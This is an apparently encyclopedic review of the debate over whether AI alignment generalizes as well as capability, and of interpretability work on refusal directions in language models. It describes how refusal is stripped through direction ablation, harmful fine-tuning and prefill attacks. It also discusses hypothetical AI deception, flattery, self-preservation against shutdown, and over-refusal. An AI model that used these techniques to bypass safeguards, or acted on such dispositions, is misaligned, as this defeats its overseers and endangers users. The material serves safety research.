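# Internal indicators of whether alignment keeps pace with capability in language models

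## The claim that capabilities outrun alignment, and the basic ideas needed to test it inside a model

An internal indicator of alignment is a quantity that researchers compute from a language model's inner workings and take as a sign of how deep its safe behaviour goes. A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Its capabilities are what it can do, such as writing code or proving theorems, and it is aligned to the extent that it uses them as its developers and the people it affects would want. Much of the interest in internal indicators comes from the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. According to this thesis, as systems grow more capable, their skills carry over to unfamiliar situations better than their good values do, so alignment falls behind. The thesis took its current form in 2022, and researchers still disagree sharply about it.

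### The argument from feedback

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Yudkowsky argues that when a system holds a wrong belief, reality "hits back". Predictions based on the belief fail, and training penalizes the failure, which corrects both the belief and the faulty reasoning behind it. But training does not correct a wrong goal that matches the intended one on every training case, even if the two differ everywhere else, because the system scores perfectly on those cases. There are also a great many such goals, whereas there is roughly one correct description of the world.

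Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), added an explanation of why skills generalise so well. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, and those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies every fact about counting apples. Soares calls this an attractor well, because systems with quite different training move towards the same general competence. He sees no similar pull towards using that competence for what humans want. He therefore expects a "sharp left turn", when some system starts to work well far outside its training but its alignment, which had seemed fine, does not carry over. He also argues that growing competence would weaken the alignment a system already has. A system that has learned to let its operators switch it off will, once it reasons well enough, recognise that almost any goal is easier to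 reach if it keeps running.

The clearest worked example comes from *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a later post by the interpretability company Goodfire AI that restates the claim. Suppose a model happened to learn from its training data that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. When it gets a logarithm wrong in use, the code that depends on the answer simulates a suspension bridge badly, and a capable model can trace the fault and drop the habit. Now suppose that training in niceness also rewarded a little flattery, and the model ended up wanting both to seem nice and to make people dependent on it. It may well notice the second desire, but whether it tries to get rid of it depends on the values it already has, because no external failure like the bad simulation shows that the desire is wrong. The post also argues that almost any training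 task rewards cleverness, even a task with bugs in it, while a sincerely well-meaning system may score slightly worse than one that takes every chance to please the grader.

Both 2022 essays use human evolution as a historical example. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an individual's genes in spreading through descendants and relatives, and it produced humans who like food and sex. Humans later became capable enough to understand genetics and reach the Moon, but they did not start caring about genetic fitness, the "goal" of the process that made them. They invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

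### The case that values generalize well

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the evolutionary example. Evolution adjusts genes once per generation, while a brain learns continuously, making about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years at a conservative two per second. Before culture, nearly everything a generation had learned was lost when it died. Culture let people pass some of it on, and even if only one ten-thousandth survived, knowledge would still accumulate around 100,000 times faster than genes change. On this account, humans leapt ahead because culture removed an unusual bottleneck. AI developers don't face that bottleneck, since they already spend most of their computing power on training one large model directly. Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of values failing to carry over to a new environment. He sees a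 person born today as a fresh training run on different data, not as an ancestral human moved to a new environment.

Pope then compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability and expected no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. For instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, should still work when developers change how much data they use to train a model of a given size. Pope urged researchers to test these predictions by picking a technique and an advance at random and trying them together.

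The more direct case for optimism is that values are easy to learn. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Beren Millidge, 2024) gives several reasons. The reward model, which scores answers during training of this kind, works well enough without much effort, even though it is often only a small layer on top of a much larger network. Judging is also generally easier than doing, as checking a proof is easier than finding one. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and lose little, but it has no comparably safe default when it doesn't know how to reach an outcome. Children know what they want long before they can get it. And language models train on text full of people discussing values, so they come to understand values mostly as a by-product of learning about the world.

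The observation about the small reward model is fair, but that model is built on the capable network and relies on its understanding. This shows that a capable model contains what is needed to judge well, but not that the model's own choices follow those judgements. Millidge also acknowledges that he does not fully understand how to instil values in the part of a system that acts from habit, and that a system optimizing hard against its reward model may find the flaws in it.

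### Where the two sides talk past each other

Proponents of the thesis accept that a model may understand human values perfectly well. Soares says in a footnote that language models may do as well on moral dilemmas as on other questions, and that anyone who finds this reassuring has misunderstood the problem. Humans now understand genetic fitness too, but they don't make it their goal. So optimists who point to a model's moral understanding are refuting a claim the pessimists did not make, and the pessimists can seem to dismiss the most plentiful evidence available.

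Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, an opinionated review of the argument, describes another mismatch between optimists and pessimists. In his summary, optimists observe that people can have preferences about things nobody knows how to do. Byrnes cannot make a super-plague, but he is firmly against anyone making one, and an AI that has absorbed that preference can apply it far beyond its present abilities. If a system is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, that motivation will guide it in a very wide range of situations. Pessimists question whether the motivation survives once a system learns on its own, without limit, and keeps changing its concepts and options.

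Byrnes does not base this claim on evolution, which he too considers a poor guide to how AI training works. He imagines a designer, Ev, who gives humans their innate drives 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa, and comes back today. People still have all of those drives, including a liking for sweet things and novelty, but they now satisfy them with ice cream and video games, which Ev never foresaw. A value can therefore persist and still lead to behavior its designer would not recognize.

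Optimists offer three replies. People may stay involved at every step and correct course, as they mostly did with the AI tools Byrnes was describing. An AI may apply its inventiveness only to its assigned task and not to its own motives. Or developers, who have better instruments than Ev, may engineer the motive directly. Byrnes doubts that human involvement will last, is undecided on whether an AI will leave its motives alone, and says only that engineering the motive is not certain to fail. He leans pessimistic, "although who knows". He also argues that the transition to open-ended learning has not happened yet and that observing present models cannot settle the matter. This objection would apply to any measurement made on those models.

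### Why look inside a model

Both sides expect models to behave well in tests for now. Soares describes an imaginary company whose AI follows instructions in video games, lets its operators remove it, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy, but these results fit both an AI with sound values and one whose good conduct will fail later. Yudkowsky adds the worse case of a system that understands its situation and behaves well in order to deceive. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says models should behave well "for the right reasons", so that people can trust them in situations they cannot check.

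An experiment on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog illustrates the difficulty. Researchers trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences: affordability for one model and pro-American values for the other. They then fine-tuned both models (trained them a little further) on an identical set of cheese preferences. Each model generalized toward the value in its own documents. A test that asked only about cheese would presumably have missed this difference, but it must lie somewhere in the weights, where researchers hope internal indicators can detect it.

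Neither camp shows much enthusiasm in its main texts for examining a model's internals. Yudkowsky complains that pictures of a network's attention do not answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?", and warns that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Pope expects most alignment techniques to survive changes in AI design. His major exception is techniques that depend on the internal structure of trained models, because a new architecture may have quite different internals.

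### Activations, directions and the other basic ideas

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the **activation**. Real activations have thousands of numbers. In a toy model that uses only two, the activation for the last token of "How do I pick a lock?" might be (2, 6) after two layers.

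Each layer adds to this list without overwriting it. The running total is the **residual stream**, and the number of entries in it is the model's width. In the toy model, the token starts as (1, 0), the first layer adds (1, 2), and the second adds (0, 4), for a total of (2, 6). Because every layer reads from this stream and adds to it, the stream is a convenient place to measure and intervene.

A **direction** is a line in the space of activations along which some concept or behaviour appears to vary. Researchers often find one by averaging the activations for each of two kinds of prompt and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose the toy model's activations average (4, 5) on requests it refuses and (1, 1) on requests it answers. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the lock-picking prompt's activations by this direction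 entry by entry and adding the results gives the prompt's position along it, 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6. The refused requests average 6.4 on this scale and the answered ones 1.4, so the model seems likely to refuse the prompt.

**Ablation** means removing something from a model to see which behaviour depends on it. In the toy model, subtracting 6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has a reading of zero along the direction. If the model now explains lock-picking and still does arithmetic as well as before, then refusal depended on the direction and arithmetic did not. Researchers also ablate individual weights and whole components.

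**Steering** adds a direction instead. If a harmless request for a soup recipe has activation (1, 1), adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (4, 5), the average for refused requests. If the model now declines to share the recipe, the direction has passed a second test. Researcher Owain Evans has worked on "persona vectors", which are directions for traits such as sycophancy or maliciousness. Writing about this work, Zershaaneh Qureshi compares the vectors to an internal dial. Qureshi cautions that they offer a way to influence behaviour but don't explain the model's full conception of an idea like "evil".

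A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain some information. In the toy model, it could be the rule "refusable if the reading is above 3.9", the midpoint between the two averages. If a probe sorts prompts correctly, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it, just as a model may understand a value without acting on it.

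A **feature** is a direction that responds to one recognizable concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For the token "Paris" in a railway timetable, three entries out of tens of thousands might be active, one for French cities, one for train travel and one for place names. Unlike the search for a refusal direction, which starts from a concept the researcher has already chosen, a dictionary can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

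The last basic idea is the difference between a **base model** and a **safety-trained model**. Developers create the base model by training a network to predict enormous amounts of text. They then train a copy of it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Given the question "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?", a base model may continue with more questions, as if the text came from a forum page, while the safety-trained model is more likely to decline or ask what has happened. Because the safety-trained model starts as a copy of the base model, the two normally have the same layers and the same width, so researchers can compare them number by number to see what safety training changed.

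### What "relative depth" means

Soares calls alignment "shallow" if it will not survive the left turn. In his essay, this means little more than that the alignment fails to generalize, which one learns only afterwards. Researchers who want to measure depth today have to use a proxy, such as how many directions carry refusal, how few weights safe behaviour needs, or how many tokens into a response safety training still makes a difference. There is no standard definition that establishes which of these is depth or whether they are all aspects of one property, and a model could be deep by one measure and shallow by another.

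"Relative" is also ambiguous, because the comparison can be made within one model or across models. Within one model, the question is whether safe behaviour is easier to remove than general ability. If deleting a small share of the weights ends refusal but leaves mathematical ability intact, refusal is the shallower of the two. Across models, the question is whether safe behaviour is built into a more capable model more or less firmly than into its predecessor. The thesis is about growth, so testing it requires comparing across models, but much of the available evidence comes from comparisons within a single model.

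The second comparison also needs a unit. If refusal depends on one direction in a model of width 2,000 and on two directions in a model of width 8,000, the count has doubled but the share of the available space has halved, and the thesis doesn't specify which number to use. Depth also doesn't show whether the values are good. The two models in the cheese experiment could hold their different values equally deeply, and a bad disposition could go as deep as a good one.

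## What each side should expect an internal measurement to show

Larger models seem to have more refusal directions than smaller ones, and both sides could claim that as evidence. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal cones, which are sets of directions where ablating any one makes a model answer harmful requests it had refused. Within the Qwen 2.5 family of open models, the larger ones appeared to support cones with more dimensions. An optimist can say that refusal has more independent supports in a more capable model. A pessimist can reply that the larger model has more room for every behaviour, because the residual stream of the 14-billion-parameter model is more than three times as wide as that of the 1.5-billion one. Wollschläger and colleagues consider the extra width a plausible explanation. To get past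 this stalemate, researchers have to write down, before they measure, which results would count for the thesis and which against it.

### What to write down in advance

A testable prediction has three parts. The safety-side quantity is the indicator, such as the number of refusal directions. The capability-side quantity comes from the same models, and may be a benchmark score, a parameter count, or the same internal measurement applied to a skill such as arithmetic. The comparison rule sets how far apart the two trends must be before anyone concludes that alignment is behind.

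Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a rule of this kind, and registered a version of it publicly before seeing the results. Canale works with the effort needed to correct a model, not with its internals. For each risk, the effort B that brings a model of capability N to a fixed safety target is

B = a × N^α

where a is a constant and the exponent α describes how fast the effort grows. If α is 1, a model ten times as capable takes ten times the effort, and if α is 0.5 it takes about three times. Canale assumes that the budget for safety grows in proportion to N, so an exponent of 1 means that alignment keeps pace. Scaling helps if the whole confidence interval for α lies below 0.9. Alignment keeps pace if the interval lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and falls into "debt" if it lies above 1.1. Any other interval counts as undetermined.

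That last verdict was needed in a pilot on seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effort, measured in computing power, scaled with an exponent of −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated dispositions such as power-seeking, so scaling helped with both. For sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever view the user expresses, the estimate was 0.89, but the interval of 0.52 to 1.27 was compatible with all three verdicts. The effort also seemed to jump at the largest size, where Canale had made only one training run, but two more runs did not repeat the jump. Without a fixed rule, Canale could easily have reported the first run as a sign of alignment debt. The rule is more useful here than the pilot's numbers, because the pilot is one author's preprint and relies on two-choice questions, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

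For most internal indicators, the rule must be reversed. Canale measures a cost, which should grow slowly, but developers want more depth. Alignment is therefore falling behind when a depth reading grows more slowly than capability, with an exponent below 0.9.

### Why a rising safety reading is not enough

Suppose that deleting 1% of a model's weights ends refusal and deleting 4% ends its ability to do arithmetic. In its successor, the figures are 2% and 16%. Refusal is now twice as hard to delete, so the developer could truthfully report that safety goes deeper than before. But arithmetic is four times as hard to delete, so refusal has gone from a quarter as deep as arithmetic to an eighth. The safety reading grew with an exponent of 0.5 relative to the capability reading. This is the pattern the thesis predicts, and detecting it requires both readings.

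In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues show one way to measure capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen general benchmarks and combined them into the single capability score that best accounts for the differences between models, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then computed how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. The correlation was 82.2% for a test of moral knowledge. For resistance to sycophancy it was −66.8%, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The moral knowledge result doesn't help decide the question, since proponents of the thesis already accept that capable models understand human values.

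A rank correlation also ignores rates of growth. If a safety score rises by one point with each generation while capability doubles, both scores rank the models in the same order and the correlation is 100%, even though safety is falling further behind. Testing the thesis therefore requires comparing how fast the two scores rise.

However, slopes from a handful of models are unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, reports that one benchmark's correlation with MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 0.85 across nine models to 0.16 across twenty. Two of the safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other across seven models (a correlation of −0.64) but not across eighteen (0.02). Canale recommends at least five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range, all trained on the same data with the same recipe.

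How a model is trained may affect its safety more than its size does. *aiXamine* (2026), which compared models of different sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, reports that safety levels off at around 4 billion parameters and depends mainly on the training that follows the base stage. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 open models, reports that this later training, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), may make safety worse. A drop in a safety reading from one release to the next may therefore come from a change in training rather than from growing capability.

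Even a clean trend can mislead if it comes only from small models. Suppose the effort to correct a model of size N is 100 × N^0.5 for ordinary failures plus N^1.5 for a rarer kind. At N = 1, the ordinary failures take 100 units of effort and the rare kind takes 1, so the total grows with an exponent of about 0.5, which looks reassuring. At N = 100, each kind takes 1,000. At N = 10,000, the rare kind takes a million and the ordinary failures take 10,000, so the exponent is close to 1.5. Canale proves that any sum of such power laws with different exponents behaves this way, and the pilot shows some sign of it. The exponent for risky dispositions rose from 0.48 across all sizes to 0.71 when Canale left out the models below 3 billion parameters. A prediction should therefore specify the range of sizes it covers and report the slope at the top of that range as well as the average.

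### Predictions for each indicator

None of the five indicators directly measures whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. To infer this from an indicator, a researcher needs an assumption, for example that behaviour carried by few directions is more easily lost when capability jumps. If the assumption is false, even an accurate reading may have no bearing on the thesis. Every reading in the table is relative to a capability-side reading from the same models.

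| Indicator | Reading if alignment falls behind | Reading if alignment keeps pace | Readings that fit both | Bridging assumption and its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal directions | The number grows more slowly than the number that carries a comparable skill | The number grows at least as fast as for the skill | The number rises in step with the model's width, or after developers vary the wording of refusals | Behaviour carried by few directions is more easily lost when capability jumps. **Only plausible**; tested for deliberate removal |
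| Response depth | Safety training still changes only the opening tokens, while training in skills reaches further | The effect of safety training reaches further as skills grow | The model recognizes harm late in a response but continues anyway | Safety confined to the opening fails once an unfamiliar situation takes the model past it. **Partly tested**, with attacks that supply the opening |
| Safety-critical weights and basins | Safety survives smaller changes to the weights, relative to skills, in each larger model | The ratio between the two holds steady or improves | Safety is easier to destroy than skills in a single model | Safety that small changes destroy will not survive further training for capability. **Only plausible**; tested for deliberate changes |
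| Value representations | Values become easier to read from activations, but their effect on behaviour lags behind that of skills | Their effect on behaviour grows as fast | Values become easier to read, with no test of their effect | A value that is easier to read has more influence on what the model does. **Tested, and false in some cases** |
| Changes between generations | New skills appear without links to the features behind refusal | Features behind refusal also respond to the new skills | Features behind refusal stay the same | Safety structure that survives an update will also govern the skills the update brought. **Only plausible** |

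For refusal directions, the evidence concerns a related claim, that behaviour carried by fewer directions is easier to remove on purpose. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter model from the OLMo 2 family. When refusals in the training data opened in more varied ways, the changes they produced in the activations spread over more directions and refusal was harder to ablate. This supports the claim about removal, but it also suggests that a low count of directions may simply reflect training refusals that open in similar ways. Labunets shows that the stable rank of the opening tokens, roughly how many distinct openings the data effectively uses, equals one divided by the share of the most common opening. If nine refusals in ten begin with the same token, the stable rank is about 1.1. If ten openings are equally common, it is 10. A developer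 might therefore raise the count by rewording refusals, without changing the model's values.

The assumption about response depth has better support. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary safety training with a staged version that suppresses unsafe text much more strongly deep into a response. Averaged over three models, suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. The staged models also held up better against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the answer so that the model starts past the point where it would usually refuse. But prefilling is only one way to get past a refusal, and these results come from models at a fixed level of ability. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that, in several model families, harm became easier to detect in the activations the further a harmful answer had gone, provided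 the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model whose safety training looks shallow may therefore represent the harm internally and still keep writing.

The evidence for the assumption about weights comes from deliberate changes to models. Canale's review of earlier work reports that deleting about 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety with little effect on its usefulness, and that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed its guardrails. Both results show a gap between safety and skills within one model, but not whether the gap widens as models grow or whether ordinary training for new skills does similar damage.

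The closest method for measuring changes between generations comes from work on further training of a single model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes two comparisons. To see whether the old structure survives, researchers keep the original model's refusal cone as a fixed reference and track how the later model's activations move relative to it. They also extract the cone again from the later model and compare it with the original to see whether its shape has changed. Neither comparison would reveal whether refusal now also covers something the older model could not do, as the bridging assumption presumes.

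### Present fragility and failure to generalize

Most of these tests involve tampering with a model by ablating a direction, deleting weights, writing the first words of its response or training it on harmful examples. The thesis is about how a model behaves in new situations without tampering. A fragile model may still generalize well if its refusal depends on one direction that responds correctly to every new kind of harmful request. A model may also resist tampering but generalize badly, if training has firmly fixed a rule that covers only the cases its developers thought of.

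Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, showed that refusal can fail to generalize even when no one has tampered with the model. They gave three open models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in rare ones such as Swahili and Khmer. The drop was much larger for Qwen 2.5 (85.6% to 28.8%) than for Gemma 2 (94.5% to 70.3%). Refusal was fragile even in the common languages. Removing a single direction cut it to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

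The same experiment is the main evidence against the assumption about value representations. A direction that Aziz and colleagues extracted from the common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones. Separation scored above 0.85 in most languages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It held even in many cases where the model went on to answer the harmful request, so the model often failed to act on information it had. However, harmful requests in rare languages tended to have lower readings along the direction, and adding more of the direction restored refusal in many of them. Measuring how accurately a probe sorts requests would therefore have missed the problem, but measuring the size of the reading might have caught it.

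Even this does not confirm the thesis, because it doesn't measure capability. If the same models also lost half of their arithmetic skill in Swahili, refusal and skill would be carrying over about equally badly. A result would support the thesis only if refusal dropped much more than skill and the gap widened in more capable models.

Some evidence suggests that fragility and poor generalization go together. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that models that give way more easily to some kinds of tampering also tend to give way to adversarial prompts held back from their training. However, this tests generalization only to other attacks, and the comparison does not follow models as they become more capable. A closer test of the bridging assumptions would record an indicator, such as the number of refusal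 directions, for each of several models, then measure how much refusal and how much ordinary skill each model loses in languages or tasks that its safety training left out. If models with fewer refusal directions lost more refusal relative to skill, that would be some evidence that the number of directions predicts generalization as well as how easily refusal can be removed.

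## Counting the directions that carry refusal

The number of refusal directions in a model depends on what qualifies as one, and researchers have revised that definition several times since 2024. Early work found a single direction in each model. Later work found several in the same model and distinguished recognizing harm from refusing. The count also varies with the search method and with how developers trained the model, which makes it hard to use as evidence about whether alignment keeps pace with capability.

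### The single direction of 2024

The usual starting point is the difference in means, the calculation that gave (3, 4) in the toy model. A researcher applies it at one layer and one token position:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ is the average activation over a set of harmful or harmless requests.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed a candidate direction at every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that worked best on separate instructions. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and ablating the chosen direction removed most of those refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless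 instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that the poses could strain the body.

In the first generation of Qwen, this effect did not weaken with size. With the direction removed, the models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 79%, 84% and 78% of the requests in a standard test. In Llama 2, the result depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. With the default prompt, the figures were 23%, 7% and 4% for the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so refusal seemed harder to remove from larger models. Without the prompt, they were 80%, 61% and 63%, and most of the trend disappeared.

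The 2024 result shows that refusal largely fails without this direction, but refusal could depend on other directions too. The search also compared only candidates from one formula and was designed to return the best one.

### Cones, and why perpendicular directions can still be linked

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They then looked for regions of such directions, called refusal cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular starting directions that uses only positive or zero amounts. If the starting directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8), because a negative amount would push against refusal.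 The refusal subspace contains every mixture of the starting directions, including those with negative amounts.

To check a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, across the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. But as they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 the benefit levelled off at four dimensions. The reported dimension therefore depends partly on how many weak directions researchers accept.

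A five-dimensional cone suggests five separate supports for refusal, since its starting directions are perpendicular. The reasoning behind this is simple. If r and v are perpendicular unit vectors, their product r · v is zero, and removing v from an activation x leaves the reading along r as it was:

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x − (v · x)(r · v) = r · x

Let r = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and x = (2, 6). Removing v from x leaves (2, 0), so the reading along r is still 2, but only at the layer where v is removed. Suppose the next layer adds half of the reading along v to the reading along r. In the intact model, this adds 3 and raises the reading along r to 5, but in the ablated model there is nothing to add and the reading stays at 2. Ablating v has therefore lowered the reading along r at the next layer, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

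Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, but ablating either one weakened the expression of the other in the later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, **representational independence**. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer under study. They measure expression by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

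Several refusal directions came close to meeting this standard in each model, although each new one tended to have less effect than the last. In the small Gemma 2 model, ablating more of them together removed more refusal, and ablating four had more effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, presumably because they were versions of the same direction. These results are better evidence that refusal depends on several directions than a count of perpendicular directions would be. The number found may still be too low, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimized every direction towards the same set of target responses, and they note that other regions of activation space might also control refusal.

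### Different kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to write hate speech, give professional advice, answer questions with missing information, attempt tasks the model cannot do, and fulfill harmless requests that only look dangerous. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

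By this measure a model has many refusal directions. Yet when Joad and colleagues added each direction to the activations, nearly all of them made the models refuse almost all harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed in how they made the models word their refusals. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made the models stress that they were not human, and the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. The models therefore had up to 11 distinct directions, but these had only about one distinct effect on whether the models refused.

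Ablation gave a third result. On a mixed set of harmful requests, ablating a direction computed from a single kind of refusal usually removed fewer than a quarter of the refusals. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed between 70% and 87%, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, which showed a small core of features that all kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features specific to one style or subject. Each direction would then be a different mix of mostly shared features. They do not claim that this holds in much larger models, whose internal mechanisms may be richer or more redundant.

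Counts based on variance also depend on which refusals are measured. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) separates refusals of harmful requests from over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless ones. It splits each group's activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the variance they explain. Explaining 80% of the variance took considerably more components for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. Two laboratories could therefore get different counts from the same model because one had more over-refusals in its test set.

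### Recognizing harm is not the same as refusing

The difference-in-means calculation contrasts harmful requests, which the model usually refuses, with harmless ones. The resulting direction might therefore represent harm, refusal or a blend of the two.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's message, the activations for answered harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, the same requests' activations resembled those for answered harmless requests. In the three 7- to 8-billion-parameter models studied, the earlier position mainly reflected harmfulness and the later one mainly reflected the decision to refuse.

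Zhao and colleagues extracted a harm direction and a refusal direction, each at a different token position. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1. To test whether the directions also have different effects, the researchers took harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" or "No", and without intervention it should say "No". Adding the harm direction tended to change the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction had made the model judge the request harmful, the answer should have changed, so this direction seems to act mostly on the reply and not on the judgement.

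Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on up to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their internal representations of harm hardly changed. A low count of refusal directions therefore doesn't show that a model represents harm poorly. They also found that harm directions differ between categories of risk more than refusal directions do. Counting at the user's last token would probably give a larger number than counting at the end of the template, but it would count harm directions rather than refusal directions.

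Two later studies support the separation but show that the layer matters. In a multilingual mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its components), *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found harm detection in the middle layers and the change that produces refusal mostly in later ones. The cosine similarity between that change and the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the angle between the harm and refusal directions varies by layer, and the two are decoupled only in certain layers. A researcher who measured a single layer might therefore conclude that the directions are separate or that they overlap, depending on the layer.

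Small cosine similarities are also weaker evidence than they look. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that activations in four open models effectively used only 8 to 15 dimensions at the token where the model is about to reply, although each activation has thousands of entries. With so few dimensions in use, unrelated directions can line up fairly well by chance. In OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, two random directions in the whole activation space would typically have a cosine similarity of 0.012, but the 95th percentile for chance at that token was 0.41. The refusal direction and a direction for moral approval or disapproval had a similarity of 0.10, which is well within the range of chance. That shows no sign of a link, but a small value would be expected at that position anyway. Tests that change behaviour, such as the one with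 the appended question, are stronger evidence.

Reblitz-Richardson tested this on OLMo 3 by swapping parts of the activations between matched pairs of requests. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the part that represents moral content. Refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm, while the model's moral judgement drew on much more of what it represented. The test used 42 pairs and one model. A less thorough comparison suggested that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content, so the pattern may not hold across models.

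### Do larger models have more refusal directions?

Wollschläger and colleagues found that cones became less effective as their dimension increased in every Qwen 2.5 model, but that the decline began at fewer dimensions in the smaller models. The larger models are wider, which may explain the difference.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. Winninger ranked refusal directions by importance, ablated the top one, top three or top five, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer. The study also included Qwen 2.5 7B, which does not reason at length, as a comparison.

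| Model | No ablation | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |

Winninger sets the threshold at half of the harmful requests. One direction is enough in the 1.7B and 4B models, though the 4B model passes by only two percentage points. The 8B model needs three directions, and the 14B model is still far below the threshold with five. If the threshold were 80%, the 1.7B model would need five directions, more than the 4B model, which would need three.

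Ablating any direction might disturb a model enough to make it comply, so Winninger also ablated random directions. Ablating up to ten of them did not change the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models, which suggests that the effect in the 8B model comes from directions related to refusal. In the 1.7B model, however, random ablation raised the rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%, so part of the 73% in the table probably reflects general fragility and not the loss of a refusal mechanism.

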